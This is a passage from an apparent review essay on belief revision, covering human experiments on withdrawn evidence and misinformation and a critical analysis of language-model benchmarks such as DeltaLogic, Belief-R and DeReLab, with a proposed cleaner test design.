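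The design also excludes several explanations that are plausible elsewhere. People have no political or personal stake in the colour of a ball. The earlier draws stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them. They had no reason to distrust the check. Nor was the result due to confused participants, because it was, if anything, slightly stronger among those who answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt. Other versions of the experiment tested further possibilities:

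- In one, 204 participants gave an estimate only at the end of each round. The shortfall was the same, so it does not depend on having already acted on the withdrawn draw.
- In another, the instructions told 164 participants that a noise ball is uninformative and "you should ignore that you have seen it". This made no significant difference.
- A further 150 participants saw only one draw before the withdrawal or second draw, and the shortfall remained.
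- When the screen showed only the current ball, 164 participants seemed to find withdrawals even harder to use, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence that withdrawals have less effect is stronger than the evidence for why. The researchers preregistered their predictions about this smaller effect, recent draws and updating after a withdrawal, but they added the formal hypothesis about complexity later. The slow, inaccurate and variable answers fit the complexity explanation, but they don't show which step people find difficult. If the difficulty is indirectness, people should also under-react to indirect news that strengthens evidence, such as news that a source is more reliable than it seemed. Removing support would then be hard because it usually requires reasoning about the evidence, which adding support usually doesn't.

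### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

Older experiments used more natural beliefs but had less control over how much people ought to change their minds. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores. The participants were 60 female high-school students in one experiment and 144 female undergraduates in another. The experimenters then told them that they had assigned the scores at random. Participants accepted this, but those given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores did. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the whole procedure also kept their impressions of the participants' ability.

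Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing that described how false impressions tend to persist. This generally eliminated participants' mistaken views of their own ability. But in the ball experiment, telling people to ignore the noise ball did not significantly help, perhaps because they still had to calculate what remained.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested beliefs about the world. They gave Stanford undergraduates two case studies, of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. For some students the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and for others he preferred cautious ones. The students wrote an explanation of the pattern. Some then learned that the cases were fictitious and that other students had received cases showing the opposite pattern.

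All the students then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters choose the risky option. The table gives the first percentage minus the second, so a positive number means the student associates risk-taking with success.

| | Cases favoured risk-taking | Cases favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| Debriefing | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |

A control group that saw no cases averaged 25.5. Both debriefed groups should have been close to that figure if the debriefing had removed the influence of the cases, but 57% of the gap between them remained. With only 70 students in the experiment, the reduction in the gap was not statistically significant.

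A second experiment, with 60 students, varied whether they wrote an explanation. The gap was 111.4 without a debriefing. After one, it was 53.5 among students who had not written an explanation and 74.3 among those who had. The effect of explaining was significant when Anderson and colleagues combined this measure with two others, but not on this measure alone.

An explanation can sustain a belief by giving the believer another argument for it. A student might reason that firefighters must take risks to rescue people, and nothing in the debriefing contradicts that. She can no longer use the cases as evidence, but she still has what looks like a separate support set. This complicates Harman's reading of perseverance, because the belief may no longer rest on the discredited evidence alone.

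Anderson and colleagues accept that some students may have had good reason to keep their belief. A fictitious case could remind a student of a real mechanism or of evidence she had overlooked. But the experimenters assigned the cases at random, and students came up with arguments for either pattern equally easily. A student who understood this should have given little weight to the argument she happened to produce. Few seem to have reasoned this way. One student in the risk-taking group, for example, warned the experimenters that they would never convince anybody of the opposite pattern.

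These experiments show that withdrawn evidence can have a lasting effect, even in people who understand and accept the withdrawal. They don't show that new evidence would have worked better than withdrawing the old evidence, because no group received genuine-looking cases that supported the opposite conclusion.

### The warehouse fire

The continued influence effect is the tendency of information to keep affecting people's reasoning after it has been corrected. In the best-known experiment on it, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as why there was so much smoke. Many still mentioned the paint or gas, even though they could recall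 the correction.

One explanation is that people draw inferences from the paint before they hear the correction, then fail to find and change them all. Johnson and Seifert call this the "editing" account in *Memory and Discredited Information*. Doyle's program solves this problem by following its recorded justifications. But in the 1994 experiments, people who read the correction straight after the false report relied on the paint as much as those who read it later, although they had less time to draw inferences from it. Failing to trace old inferences therefore can't be the whole explanation.

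In a related conference paper, Johnson and Seifert also found that people continued to use discredited information when it supplied a cause for the events, but not when the story mentioned the same content incidentally. Withdrawing the paint leaves the reader without an explanation for the fire.

The finding of Gonçalves and colleagues that people respond better to direct evidence would explain why a correction helps more when it supplies an alternative. Johnson and Seifert's participants referred to the paint and gas less often when the correction came with evidence of another cause, arson, than when it merely said that the closet was empty. Evidence of arson is also direct evidence against an accident with paint, so a correction that supplies an alternative combines a withdrawal with new opposing evidence.

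*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections left a small effect of misinformation. The average correlation was −.05 and barely reached statistical significance. Corrections worked better if they were coherent and fitted the audience's worldview. The effect may also depend on the kind of judgement. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found only mixed evidence that retracted misinformation continues to influence impressions of people.

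A recent dispute shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of corrections to science misinformation reports, in its corrected version, an average "debunking effect" of 0.11 standard deviations, which is not significantly different from zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) attribute this result to the pooling of two different effects: how far a correction lowers belief, and how much of the misinformation's influence remains afterwards.

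Suppose false evidence raises belief in a quack cure by 40 points and a correction then lowers it by 20, leaving 20. If the amount removed counts as positive and the amount left as negative, the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the added belief. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, and concludes that the diet had no effect. When he separated the two effects in the same data, he found that corrections lowered belief by 0.48 standard deviations on average and that 0.39 remained.

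Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer that they never claimed corrections do nothing, and put the amount removed at 0.39. They pooled the effects partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Researchers who study corrections may not publish when a correction fails, and those who study persistence may not publish when little persists.

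Most of the experiments measured only one of the two effects, so the averages come largely from different studies. Comparing them therefore does not establish that corrections remove slightly more than half of the influence of misinformation. Simmons himself warns against citing the averages, because the studies are so unlike one another.

In a passage quoted by Chan and Albarracín, Albarracín and Zhou calculate from an earlier meta-analysis that introducing a new belief is 34 times more effective than correcting an old one. This ratio does not isolate the difficulty of removing support, because the relative strength of the messages it compares is unknown. A detailed story about a fire and a one-line correction, for example, differ in much more than the direction they should move belief.

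### When partial correction is reasonable

A reader who doubts a correction should keep some of the original belief. Suppose that the probability of toxic smoke is 80% if there was paint in the closet and 10% if there wasn't. A reader hears about the paint, then hears the correction, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the correction is wrong. Her probability for toxic smoke should be

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

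Someone who never heard about the paint might say 10%. The 14-point difference would look like continued influence, but the reader has made no mistake. Similarly, juries do not always disregard evidence when a judge tells them to, but Gonçalves and colleagues point out that inadmissible evidence is often informative.

Why an item is withdrawn can also matter. In the ball experiment, the computer picks the draw to check at random. Suppose instead that it looks for noise balls among the draws and, if there are any, announces one of them at random. A participant who has seen two yellow balls should estimate 69%. The computer then announces that the first was noise. With random checks the correct answer would fall to 60%, but here it falls only to 67%. If both balls had been noise, the computer might have announced the second instead, so its choice of the first makes it more likely that the second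 was the truth ball.

A participant who moved from 69% to 67% would therefore be right under one procedure but would have moved too little under the other. Most corrections outside the laboratory are selective, since fact-checkers and journals do not choose what to examine at random. Few of the older studies described how the evidence came to be withdrawn in enough detail to determine how far belief should have moved.

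### Conclusions that people drop easily

People sometimes give up conclusions. In Ruth Byrne's 1989 suppression task, one group read two premises: "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write." In this group, 96% concluded that she would study late. A second group read the same premises plus a third, "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library," and only 38% drew the conclusion.

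In classical logic the conclusion still follows from the first two premises. By that standard, most of the second group made the opposite error to inertia. But people seldom assume that everyday conditionals have no exceptions, and the additional sentence reminds them of one: the library might be closed. The sentence is not an undercutting defeater, because nobody has said that the library is closed. A reasoner who assumes that libraries are open unless she hears otherwise would still draw the conclusion, but one who wants to check first would not.

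A third group read an additional sentence that gave an alternative reason for studying late, "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library", and 96% of them drew the conclusion, so participants were not simply confused by the longer problem. They distinguished a further reason from a further requirement, and only a requirement could block the inference.

Each group read all its premises together, so the 38% figure measures how many people were willing to draw the conclusion, not how many would have given it up after drawing it. Belief-R, a test for language models, adapts the task by presenting the additional premise later.

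Elio and Pelletier, in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, studied which beliefs people give up once they have reached a conclusion. In one of their examples, a colleague stays at a particular hotel whenever she is in New York and the Rangers, an ice hockey team, are playing at home. You believe both are true this weekend, but the hotel tells you that she isn't there. You could give up the rule about the hotel, your belief that she is in New York, or your belief that the Rangers are playing at home.

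In three experiments with problems of this kind, people gave up the conditional more readily than the plain fact, although either choice would have removed the contradiction. The preference was stronger for everyday stories than for abstract symbols. This conflicts with Gärdenfors's advice to protect laws over single facts, but the conditional about hotels describes a habit rather than a law of nature, and people may reasonably expect it to have exceptions. In two further experiments, people's choices matched none of four formal definitions of the smallest possible change.

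## Experiments on language models: inserting and deleting a premise

Dhanda's *DeltaLogic* is the most direct test of the asymmetry in language models. It slightly changes the premises of a logic problem and asks the same question again. One model answered correctly every time the test added a supporting premise and failed every time it removed one. But the correct answer after every removal was "Uncertain", so a model that avoids that answer would fail even if it followed the change in the evidence.

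### How DeltaLogic works

Dhanda took the problems from two existing collections, FOLIO and ProofWriter. FOLIO contains short stories with translations into formal logic, and ProofWriter contains artificial facts and rules, such as "Anne is blue" and "blue people are quiet". In both, the model classifies a statement as True if the premises imply it, False if they imply its negation, and Uncertain if they imply neither.

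An episode has four turns:

1. The model answers the question from the original premises.
2. It may briefly explain which premise matters most.
3. It sees the edited premises.
4. It answers the same question again and states whether the answer should change.

There are four kinds of edit. Support insertion adds a premise that supports the statement, and a defeating fact is a new premise that counts against it. Support removal deletes a fact the statement depends on. Irrelevant addition, a control, adds a fact that has no bearing on the question, so the answer should stay the same.

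Initial accuracy is the share of correct answers before the edit, and revision accuracy is the share after it. The inertia rate is the share of episodes in which the model keeps its old answer, among those where its first answer was right and the correct answer then changes. The over-flip rate is the share of controls in which a model that was right at first changes its answer. This differs from over-retraction after a premise is withdrawn, because the controls only add premises. The abstention rate is the share of all answers after the edit that are "Uncertain".

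A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The prompt ended with "Label:", and Dhanda calculated the probability the model gave each of the three labels as the continuation, then took the most probable label as the answer instead of having the model write one freely.

This avoids misreading a long reply, but the result can depend on how the calculation treats labels of different lengths. The main text of *DeltaLogic* describes averaging the log-probabilities of a label's tokens, while the formula in the appendix adds them. Suppose "True" is one token with probability 0.40, and "Uncertain" is two tokens with probabilities 0.30 and 0.90. Adding the log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which gives "Uncertain" 0.27, so "True" is chosen. If they are averaged instead, "Uncertain" gets the square root of 0.27,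 about 0.52, and is chosen over "True".

### What the models did

Dhanda built 100 episodes but ran only some of them, because the experiments used ordinary processors without graphics chips. Two small models from the Qwen3 family answered one set of 30, and a larger Qwen3 model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered a different set of 20. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and Phi-4-mini has just under four billion. All four are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

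| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of episodes | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct before the edit | 30% | 67% | 65% | 95% |
| Correct after the edit | 40% | 47% | 45% | 85% |
| Inertia rate | 40% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Over-flip rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| "Uncertain" after the edit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The evidence for an asymmetry comes from the scores for each kind of edit. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time support was inserted, but wrong every time support was removed or a defeating fact was added. Qwen3-4B also failed every removal, while Phi-4-mini got 66.7% of them right. Dhanda concludes that models handle an added premise that explicitly supports the answer more easily than they revise a belief that has lost its support.

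These scores are based on very few episodes. *DeltaLogic* does not give the number for each kind of edit, but in a set of 20 that includes all four kinds, a score of 66.7% probably means the model handled two removals out of three correctly, or four out of six. If there were six, a model that failed them all could still have a true success rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

### A model that never answers "Uncertain"

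The last row of the table shows another possible explanation for the failures. Neither Qwen3-1.7B nor Qwen3-4B ever answered "Uncertain" after an edit. Since that was the correct answer after every removal, both were bound to score zero on removals.

Qwen3-0.6B answered "Uncertain" after every edit and was right in 40% of the 30 episodes, so "Uncertain" was the correct final answer in 12 of them. On the same episodes, Qwen3-1.7B got all 12 of these wrong and made 16 errors in total, so it missed only four of the 18 episodes in which the answer was True or False. Its accuracy on those 18 was 78%, compared with 67% on the whole set before the edits.

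A reasoner that follows every inference perfectly but never uses the third label would answer correctly after every insertion that makes a statement True and incorrectly after every removal, even if removal were no harder for it than addition. It would also tend to show inertia, because when it loses its support for "True" and must choose between True and False, it has no reason to switch to "False".

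The asymmetry would reverse in a reasoner with the opposite habit. Qwen3-0.6B answered "Uncertain" to everything, so it passed every removal but failed every insertion whose correct answer was True. Dhanda recognises that passing the removals this way is not real revision.

Phi-4-mini is the most informative of the four models because it used all three labels. It got a third of the removals wrong, but that may be only one or two episodes.

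### Why removals end in "Uncertain"

When consistent premises make a statement True, deleting one of them can leave it True or make it Uncertain, but can't make it False. This follows from monotonicity, the rule that adding premises to a set never removes any of its implications. If the remaining premises implied that the statement was false, the original set would have implied this too, and so would have been inconsistent.

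By the same argument in reverse, adding a premise can change the answer only from Uncertain to True or False, as long as the premises stay consistent.

| Edit | Changes of answer that are possible | Cases in which the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a premise | Uncertain → True, Uncertain → False | All three labels |
| Removing a premise | True → Uncertain, False → Uncertain | All three labels |

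So with these three labels and ordinary logic, a test made up of cases where the answer should change can't balance the labels, because every removal ends in "Uncertain" and every addition ends in one of the other two. Park and colleagues met the same limit with FOLIO and ProofWriter, where all the withdrawals they built to change the answer end in "Unknown". Two of their other tasks, choosing a candidate and tracking a person's location, avoid this limit.

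The table also helps to interpret one of Dhanda's figures that fits less well. Qwen3-1.7B had an inertia rate of 60%, so it changed its answer in 40% of the answer-changing episodes that it had first got right. If those were insertions, it had correctly answered "Uncertain" before the edit, so it could use the label. If they were removals, it switched from one definite answer to the other, so it reacted to the loss of support but chose the wrong label. Dhanda counts "Uncertain" only among the answers after the edit, so the published figures don't show which happened.

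### One model on two sets of problems

*DeltaLogic* has a second confound. All its insertions and defeating facts come from FOLIO, and all its removals come from ProofWriter. Any difference between the collections will therefore look like a difference between adding and removing support.

The difference can be large. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 500 withdrawals from each collection, all of which changed the correct answer from True or False to Unknown. They had the model answer without writing out its reasoning.

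| Qwen3-4B | FOLIO | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the withdrawal | 41.4% | 69.0% |
| Correct after an answer-changing withdrawal | 91.0% | 15.4% |

Qwen3-4B appears to handle lost support very well on FOLIO but hardly at all on ProofWriter. The comparison is imperfect, because the ProofWriter cases remove three items at once and the FOLIO cases only one, and because Park and colleagues made their 500 FOLIO test cases by varying 24 originals. Still, the model's failure on Dhanda's ProofWriter removals does not show how it would have handled removals from FOLIO.

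In some of the explanations that Park and colleagues collected, a model identifies the loss of support but still chooses the wrong label. In one ProofWriter case, Qwen3-32B wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" and then answered False. The model's mistake was about what the labels mean. False would be the right answer under the closed world assumption, which treats anything the premises do not imply as false.

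### "Unknown" as a habit

Other models answer "Unknown" too often. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 204 problems in FOLIO's validation set, written in logical notation. The models had to reply with only a label, without reasoning, and were told to answer "Unknown" only if the premises left both True and False possible. GPT-5.2 still answered "Unknown" to 41.5% of the problems whose correct answer was True or False, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 72.6%.

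When the correct answer was "Unknown", the models gave that answer 88.4% and 81.2% of the time. If the same rates held after an edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be right after about 81% of the removals that change the answer, but after at most 27% of the insertions that change it. A test like Dhanda's would then suggest that adding support is much harder than removing it.

The models were able to solve many of the problems they had wrongly answered "Unknown". Huang and colleagues also asked each model about the statement's negation, which must be False if the statement is True. If an answer was still "Unknown", they asked the model to look again, and then asked narrower yes-or-no questions about what the premises imply. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's unwarranted "Unknown" answers from 72.6% to 53.3% with no further training, but it also led the model to give definite answers to more of the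 problems for which "Unknown" was correct.

Language models may choose "Unknown" simply because it is offered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose answers were all True or False. When they added "Unknown" as an option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When the models answered those same problems again without the option, they got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

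Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words, such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", and the models chose these almost as often. In one reply, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

These experiments show that the frequency of the third label depends on the model, the collection and the wording of the question, by margins as large as the asymmetry in *DeltaLogic*. They do not show that removing support is as easy as adding it, because none of them edits the premises. To test whether label use explains Qwen3-1.7B's failures, one could show it the premises that remain after each removal in a new conversation. If it still never answered "Uncertain", its failures would have nothing to do with revising a belief.

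### Longer sequences of changes

Two other benchmarks test how models respond to a series of changes. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025 workshop paper) removes or adds facts and rules at every turn of a conversation, and the model must reassess its conclusion each time. Helwe and colleagues found that models often fail to stay logically consistent as they update. This finding combines additions and removals, so it does not show which is harder.

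A separate score for the removals in *ReviseQA* would not settle the question either. According to Park and colleagues, the benchmark removes premises only in edits that change the answer, and sometimes adds negated facts in the same edit. A model could do well on these removals by changing its answer whenever a premise disappears. When the edit also adds a negated fact, the model may be responding only to that new opposing evidence.

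*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios against the AGM postulates for revision and further postulates for repeated revision. The models nearly always accepted the new information and kept their beliefs consistent, but they often changed more than they had to and gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. Over several revisions, they showed both inertia and over-retraction.

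This resembles the asymmetry, since the models were good at accepting a new statement and bad at working out what else should change. But the second task is harder. To accept a new statement, a model only has to repeat what it has just read, while to leave the right beliefs alone, it has to check each of them against the new statement. The benchmark also can't isolate removal, because by the Levi identity, a revision that conflicts with earlier beliefs combines a removal with an addition.

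Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but got worse faster over a series of them. A test with one edit per episode, like *DeltaLogic*, may therefore rank models wrongly for long conversations.

### A test that would isolate removal

A better test would cross two factors: whether the edit adds or removes a premise, and whether the correct answer changes. It would also need every answer to be equally common in all four combinations. A task with a default rule can meet that condition, unlike three-way logic problems.

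Suppose the workshop orders from the supplier the manager has named, or from the cheapest one if she has named none. There are two suppliers, Hill and Marsh, and Hill is cheaper.

| Edit | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Add a statement that the manager has named a supplier | She names Marsh: Hill → Marsh | She names Hill: Hill → Hill |
| Remove that statement | She had named Marsh: Marsh → Hill | She had named Hill: Hill → Hill |

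If Marsh is cheaper in half of the episodes, each supplier is the correct final answer equally often in every cell, so a model can't improve its score by favouring one name. "Uncertain" is never correct. Park and colleagues' candidate task has this form, but they withdraw the statement and never add it.

One imbalance remains, because the model can read the answer from a single statement after an addition but has to compare prices after a removal. To offset this, half of the episodes could reverse the rule, so that the workshop orders from the cheapest supplier if there is a notice to review prices and from its regular supplier otherwise. In those episodes, the model would have to compare prices after the notice is added but not after it is removed.

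The test should also present each final set of premises to the model in a new conversation, much as Gonçalves and colleagues compared people who saw a draw withdrawn with people who had never seen it. The cost of an edit is then

accuracy on the final premises in a new conversation − accuracy on the same premises after the edit.

If a model scores 95% in a new conversation and 80% after a premise is removed, its score drops by 15 points. If the corresponding scores for adding a premise are 90% and 85%, the drop is 5 points, so removal lowers the score by 10 points more than addition does. A model that is biased against a label or bad at comparing prices also makes those errors in the new conversation, so they largely cancel out when the scores are subtracted.

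If a model chooses the wrong supplier at first, the episode can't test whether it would have kept the right one for too long. Dhanda's inertia rate leaves such episodes out, so it covers different episodes for different models. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using multiple-choice questions in which any option the model chooses is correct, so its skill at the task does not affect the measure of consistency. The workshop task could do the same if the suppliers started with equal prices, the rule allowed either, and the edit depended on which one the model chose.

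The two columns of the table have to be scored separately. If the model makes more errors on removals than on additions only when the answer should change, its special difficulty is inertia. If it does so only when the answer should stay the same, the difficulty is over-retraction. More errors on removals in both columns would be the clearest evidence that removal itself is harder. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% accuracy by the usual statistical standards would require about 290 independent episodes in each cell, nearly ten times the total in the larger of Dhanda's two sets.

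## Experiments on language models: the arrival of a defeater

When a reasoner encounters a defeater, it has to recognise that the new information counts against its conclusion and then change its answer. The early tests of language models each examined only one of these steps.

In 2020, Rachel Rudinger and colleagues tested recognition with a defeasible version of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text supports another. The model receives a text, a conclusion that someone might reasonably draw from it, and a further piece of information, which it classifies as strengthening or weakening the inference. Given the courier's message and the conclusion that the part arrived, it should classify "the system sends these messages at departure" as weakening the inference. It does not have to state whether it still believes that the part arrived. Even small models now do fairly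 well at this classification. Deveci and colleagues measured 82.4% accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion parameters.

In *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether models change their answers. Their dataset, Belief-R, turns the suppression task into two steps. The model draws a conclusion from two premises, then answers again after seeing a third. In 1,074 questions the third premise suggests a further requirement, such as the library being open, and the expected answer becomes "she may or may not study late". In another 670 it gives another reason for studying, and the answer should stay the same.

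The roughly 30 models tested were generally poor at revising beliefs, and those that did better when an update was needed tended to do worse when it wasn't. Differences in how readily models chose "may or may not" could alone produce this trade-off, as with the "Unknown" label in the previous section.

The answer key is also open to dispute. The question is what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises, and in classical logic it still follows that she will study late. The expected answers instead match what most people said in the psychological experiments, so a model that takes "necessarily" literally will seem unable to revise. This may partly explain why Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length before answering, almost never revised its conclusions on Belief-R in the tests by Deveci and colleagues. It scored 49.9 on a measure that averages accuracy on the two groups, where a model that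 never revised would score 50.

### How DeReLab works

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) asked models both questions about the same update. Their program, DeReLab, builds a graph of rules and facts, turns it into a conversation and reveals new facts one at a time. After each fact, a second program works out the correct answer from everything revealed so far. It lets specific information override general information, and returns "unknown" if conflicting lines of support are equally specific.

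The objects have invented names, such as Kitylu and Zibber, so that a model can't answer from memory, as it could if asked whether penguins fly. With real names, accuracy in one main type of conversation changed by less than five percentage points for each of the seven models checked.

That type is called default reasoning. A simplified example starts with three premises:

- the Zibber is a tool;
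- tools are generally made of titanium;
- things made of titanium are generally stored indoors.

The model should at first answer "yes" when asked whether the Zibber is stored indoors. It is then told that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about tools. This is a defeating update because it breaks the only chain of support for "yes". The harder conversations have chains of 10 to 20 properties, so a model may have to trace the effect of an exception through many rules.

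Some updates come from two experts, one more reliable than the other. If the less reliable expert denies that the Zibber is made of titanium and the more reliable one then affirms it, the conclusion returns by reinstatement. The more reliable expert may instead supply a shortcut, such as "tools are generally stored indoors". The conclusion then returns because it has a new support set, although the link through titanium is still broken.

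After each update, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the information supports the hypothesis. In default reasoning, it also classifies the update as strengthening, weakening or having no effect on that support. The prompt limits the reply to the answer.

### Supporting and defeating updates

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models on 900 conversations containing 18,390 questions. They ran one of them, Qwen3-32B, both with and without extended thinking, a form of chain-of-thought.

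Their main comparison uses only the turns on which the model's own previous answer was "yes". They subtract the share of next answers that are correct after a defeating update from the share that are correct after a supporting one. GPT-5.1 was right after 97.0% of supporting updates but only 3.5% of defeating ones, a gap of 0.94. These figures come from more than 1,200 updates of each kind, whereas Dhanda's conclusions about defeating facts in *DeltaLogic* are based on a handful of episodes.

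The table shows six of the ten configurations. The first three columns of figures are for default reasoning, and the last is for inheritance, where objects take on the properties of their categories.

| | Correct after a supporting update | Correct after a defeating update | Called the defeating update "weakening" | Correct after a defeating update, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
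| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 68.6% |

With extended thinking, Qwen3-32B's accuracy in default reasoning rose by 57 points after defeating updates and fell by about 10 after supporting ones, which reduced the gap between the two from 0.67 to 0.01. In conversations where the correct answer had changed by the end, the model finished on its original answer 3.2% of the time, down from 48.3%. It could therefore usually work out what a defeater implied if it had room to reason. When it had to reply at once, it may have repeated its last answer because that took no further inference.

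Sadhu and colleagues also found a result that fits this explanation. In five of the nine configurations whose probabilities they analysed, the probability of the correct answer fell as the update moved further from the hypothesis in the graph. For Gemma-4-31B, it fell by about six percentage points with each step.

### Is the gap confirmation bias?

Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. But their comparison can't distinguish this bias from two simpler habits: ignoring every update and repeating the previous answer, or always answering "yes". After a supporting update, a model that has already said "yes" is correct if it says "yes" again. A model with either habit would have a gap of 1, close to GPT-5.1's 0.94.

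The table compares how three imaginary reasoners would do in four situations. The third reasoner accepts any evidence that does not conflict with its current answer.

| | Said "yes", then a supporting update | Said "yes", then a defeating update | Said "no", then an update that makes "yes" correct | Said "unknown", then an update that makes "yes" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its last answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
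| Always says "yes" | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Resists evidence against its answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

All three do the same in the first two situations, which determine the gap. The other two situations would tell them apart, but DeReLab's analysis excludes supporting updates that follow a "no", and the published tables don't include accuracy for updates that follow an "unknown".

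Confirmation bias also implies that supporting evidence has too much influence, but a yes-or-no answer can't show this once the answer is already "yes". In the ball experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, participants gave probabilities, which showed that they overreacted to new draws supporting their current belief. Sadhu and colleagues recorded the open-weight models' probabilities for each answer, so the same test would be possible with those models.

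Repetition alone does not explain all the results either. GPT-5.1 did not simply repeat itself in inheritance conversations, where it answered correctly after 71.2% of defeating updates. Llama-3.1-8B erred in both directions in those conversations. It answered correctly after only 25.5% of defeating updates, yet in the branching hierarchies it switched to a wrong answer after about a third of the updates that should have changed nothing.

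### Recognising a defeater without acting on it

GPT-5-mini called 95.4% of defeating updates "weakening" but gave the correct new answer after only 20.3% of them. So it labelled the effect correctly but answered the main question wrongly on at least 75% of these updates. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as a model knowing the right answer but not giving it, and conclude that the model understood the update but failed to revise the belief.

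That conclusion depends on what the wrong answers were. Sadhu and colleagues write that models with this pattern go on answering "yes", but the published accuracy figures do not show how many of the wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown". Sadhu and colleagues also describe the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no", but in the example, learning that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about tools gives no reason to think that it is kept outdoors. "No" is correct if the question is whether the information supports the hypothesis. If a model takes the question to be whether the Zibber is stored indoors, it should answer "unknown", and it could also call the update "weakening" without inconsistency.

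Two other results suggest that GPT-5-mini often did this. It ended with its original answer in only 2.0% of the default-reasoning cases where that answer had become wrong, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.1. It may have kept "yes" for a turn before dropping it.

The other result is its score of 99.7% after defeating updates in inheritance conversations. The prompt there tells the model to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks the inheritance and "unknown" if it can't tell. The default-reasoning prompt lists the same three answers without defining them. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the larger gaps in default reasoning to its more varied updates, but the difference in instructions could also contribute. Neither explanation covers every model, because five of the ten configurations, including Gemma-4-31B, had a larger gap in inheritance. A count of each model's "yes" and "unknown" answers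 after defeating updates would show how much of the failure is inertia.

In the main experiment, Sadhu and colleagues asked each model whether the hypothesis was supported before asking it to label the update's effect, so the model might have produced a label simply to match its first answer. They therefore reversed the order for six open-weight models.

| | "Weakening" labels correct, original order | "Weakening" labels correct, reversed order | Gap, original order | Gap, reversed order |
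|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.0% | 26.4% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88.7% | 20.9% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 41.4% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 73.2% | 28.8% | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% | 53.3% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0% | 34.9% | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Five of the six models recognised defeaters less often when they had to label the update before judging whether the hypothesis still stood. They also labelled supporting updates less accurately, which suggests that an update's effect is harder to judge in that order. The gap between defeaters and supporting updates grew in five models and barely changed in the sixth, so it does not depend on asking about the hypothesis first.

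Matching an earlier answer can explain a correct label only if that answer was correct. This may explain the correct labels from Gemma-4-31B, which had usually revised correctly. It doesn't explain those from Qwen3-32B in the original order, where the model gave a wrong answer and then the right label on about half of all defeating updates. Even in the reversed order, it labelled at least 23% of defeating updates correctly and then answered wrongly. Qwen3-32B therefore still sometimes recognises a defeater without acting on it, though less often than the original figures suggested. GPT-5-mini, which had the largest gap between recognising and acting, was not tested in the reversed order.

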